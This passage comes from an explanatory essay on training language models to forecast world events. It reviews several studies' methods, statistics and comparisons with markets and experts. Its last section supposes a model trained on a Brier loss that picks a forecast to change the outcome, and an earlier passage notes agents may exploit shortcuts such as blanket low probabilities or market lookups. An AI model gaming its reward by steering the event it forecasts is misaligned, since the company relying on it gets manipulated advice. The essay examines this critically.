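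Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading. For each question, the model bought one share of whichever side its forecast implied was underpriced, at the market price plus one cent for costs. It spent $433 and made $52, a 12% return. If the market prices were the true probabilities and the bets were independent, the standard deviation of the total profit would be at most about $17, so luck alone would rarely produce a profit this large. But if the bets were correlated enough to be equivalent to a quarter as many independent bets, each four times as large, the standard deviation would be about $34, and a $52 profit would not be unusual.

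The profit is also weak evidence that the training helped, because every model tested made money, including o1 with $39. Almost all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The width of the confidence interval, 8.0 to 15.7 points, suggests that about 650 questions, or half the test set, were in this range. Some were probably toss-ups, such as sports matches. Others may have been markets where few people had traded yet, and a real trader might not have found anyone willing to sell at those prices.

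Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary system generated the additional questions. Two of the earlier study's three authors also work there.

### Keeping the answer out of the question

Training on past events works only if the prompt doesn't give away the answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The models were instructed not to give away the answer, but more than 40% of the selected questions contained it.

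Training Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting. Once the leaks were removed, training improved it. Training on 10,000 questions that were also filtered for quality worked better than training on 30,000 filtered only for leaks.

Open-ended questions also reduce the role of luck in training. Faulty reasoning often leads to the right answer on a yes/no question, but it rarely leads to the right name. The model states an answer and the probability $c$ that it is correct. A Brier-type reward gives it $2c - c^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability $q$, the expected reward is

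$$2qc - c^2,$$

which is highest at $c = q$, where it equals $q^2$. An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

Chandak and colleagues added a bonus of 1 for each correct answer. This raises the expected reward for the 10% guess to 0.11, and an honest $c$ is still optimal because the bonus doesn't depend on $c$. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

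The final model trained on about 52,000 of these questions and 2,000 yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The test used 302 questions from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets that weren't in the training data. The articles in the prompts dated from at least a month before each outcome. The model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, although some larger models were more accurate. With 302 questions, accuracy has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points, so close rankings could easily change.

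Other results are harder to explain by a lucky set of events. The training also improved models from the Llama and Gemma families, and it made Qwen3-8B better calibrated on general science and factual questions. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, again reports that training on the uncurated questions lowers performance.

Another way to prevent leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three agents of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Every evening, each agent searched the web and forecast 500 events due to resolve the next day. The system then looked up the outcomes and updated the agent with GRPO, using the negative Brier loss as the reward. In a five-day check, about 36% of outcomes weren't available in time, and the system discarded those questions. At that rate, eight days of training would have provided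 about 2,600 outcomes.

Accuracy, Brier loss and calibration generally improved over the eight days for all three agents. But Han and colleagues tested every daily version on the same 500 questions on a single day, so the confidence intervals don't reflect how results vary between days. The trained agents also did better on a second benchmark that ran for five days, with at most 50 questions a day.

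The agents may have learned something simpler than judgment about events. One example question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The answer to such narrow questions is usually "no", so an agent can improve by giving them all low probabilities. The agents could also look up prediction-market prices, which Han and colleagues acknowledge may be a large advantage.

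### Small differences on few questions

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions without showing it the market price. They used a single pass of GRPO, with eight rollouts per question and a reward of 1 minus the Brier loss. The model chose its own web searches, and filters removed pages with information from after the forecast date.

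On 265 test questions, the trained model had a loss of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Three other commercial models had losses 0.019 to 0.032 higher than the trained model's. Afifi and colleagues say that their model outperformed every frontier model tested, but they give no confidence intervals. If two models' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, the difference in loss has a standard error of about 0.006, three times the gap between the trained model and Opus. Detecting a gap that small with the standard test would take about 20,000 questions.

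Both models did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. The market price scored 0.189. On the 104 questions where the market price was between 30% and 70%, the trained model scored 0.274 and Opus scored 0.281.

The clearer improvement is over the same model before training. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions on which it submitted a forecast rose from 79% to almost 100%. The higher submission rate reflects learning to finish the task, which is useful but isn't judgment about events. The paper's authors all work at the company Future Principle.

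Hiding the market price raised the loss by 0.055 to 0.075 for the commercial models and by about 0.04 for the Qwen model, several times any training effect that Afifi and colleagues measured. An agent in FutureWorld could therefore have improved a great deal just by learning to look up prices.

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tests on 230 events, with four rollouts per forecast date. The extra rollouts don't reduce the role of luck in how those events turned out, so they don't make up for the small number of events.

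### The comparison with expert forecasters

Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, reports the results on a scale where always predicting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Without Mantic's research and tools, the model gained only 3 points.

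A constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, scored 22.3 points. That is almost half the trained model's score, and it requires no knowledge of the individual questions, so beating a constant 50% is weak evidence of judgment.

Mantic's system also beat the community forecast and most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition. The system used ordinary models without the outcome training, so its success is not evidence of whether the training works. One tournament covers only a limited set of events, some of which may be related.

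Experts still do better than models in broader comparisons. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), professional forecasters beat the bots by a large margin in each of four quarterly Metaculus tournaments. In May 2026 the professionals still led every individual bot, although the bots were steadily improving. Most claims that models have caught up with the best humans come from tests on past events, and live tests with many questions haven't reliably confirmed those claims.

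Recent models also forecast less accurately than prediction markets. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a Brier loss of 0.205 in a Polymarket test, 0.071 worse than the market price at the time of the forecast.

Scores from different sets of questions can't show which forecaster is better. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists older results from ForecastBench, a regularly updated benchmark, with losses (lower is better) of 0.096 for *superforecasters* (people with an exceptional forecasting record), 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best language model. GPT-5.5 later had a loss of 0.184 on ForecastBench. The benchmark replaces its questions, and some sets are harder than others, so the higher loss doesn't show that models have become worse.

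### When someone acts on the forecast

None of these studies tested whether a trained model chooses well when its choice changes the outcome. The trading simulation comes closest, but it assumed that buying one share wouldn't move the price, and the event's outcome also showed what the opposite bet would have earned. Afifi and colleagues' agent learned to make choices about its searches, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question after training. Those searches changed the information the agent had without affecting the event, and it could try different ones in eight rollouts of the same question.

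An accurate forecaster can give bad advice. In the earlier example of a firm whose managers used the sound option mainly in hard cases, the sound option succeeded 48% of the time and the poor one 62%. A model that can't tell easy cases from hard ones minimizes its Brier loss on those records by forecasting 48% and 62%. These forecasts are well calibrated on the records, but a manager who follows them will always choose the poor option, which then succeeds only 50% of the time instead of the forecast 62%.

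A scoring rule can also stop rewarding honest forecasts when the forecast influences the event. Suppose a machine fails 30% of the time without a service and 2% of the time with one, and the company services it whenever the forecast of failure is above 10%. Any forecast above 10% then leads to a failure rate of 2%, and any other forecast leads to a failure rate of 30%, so no forecast can match the failure rate that results from it.

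Training on the Brier loss would teach the model to forecast just over 10%, because that triggers the service and gives an expected loss of about 0.026, compared with at least 0.25 for any forecast that doesn't trigger it. The model would be choosing its forecast for the effect on the machine. That effect is useful here, but the loss rewards any forecast that makes the event easier to predict, even if it harms the company.

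The company could instead ask for two forecasts, one with a service and one without. The correct answers would be 2% with a service and 30% without. But the company can check the second forecast only by leaving some machines unserviced, which it normally avoids. The lender has the same problem with rejected applicants.
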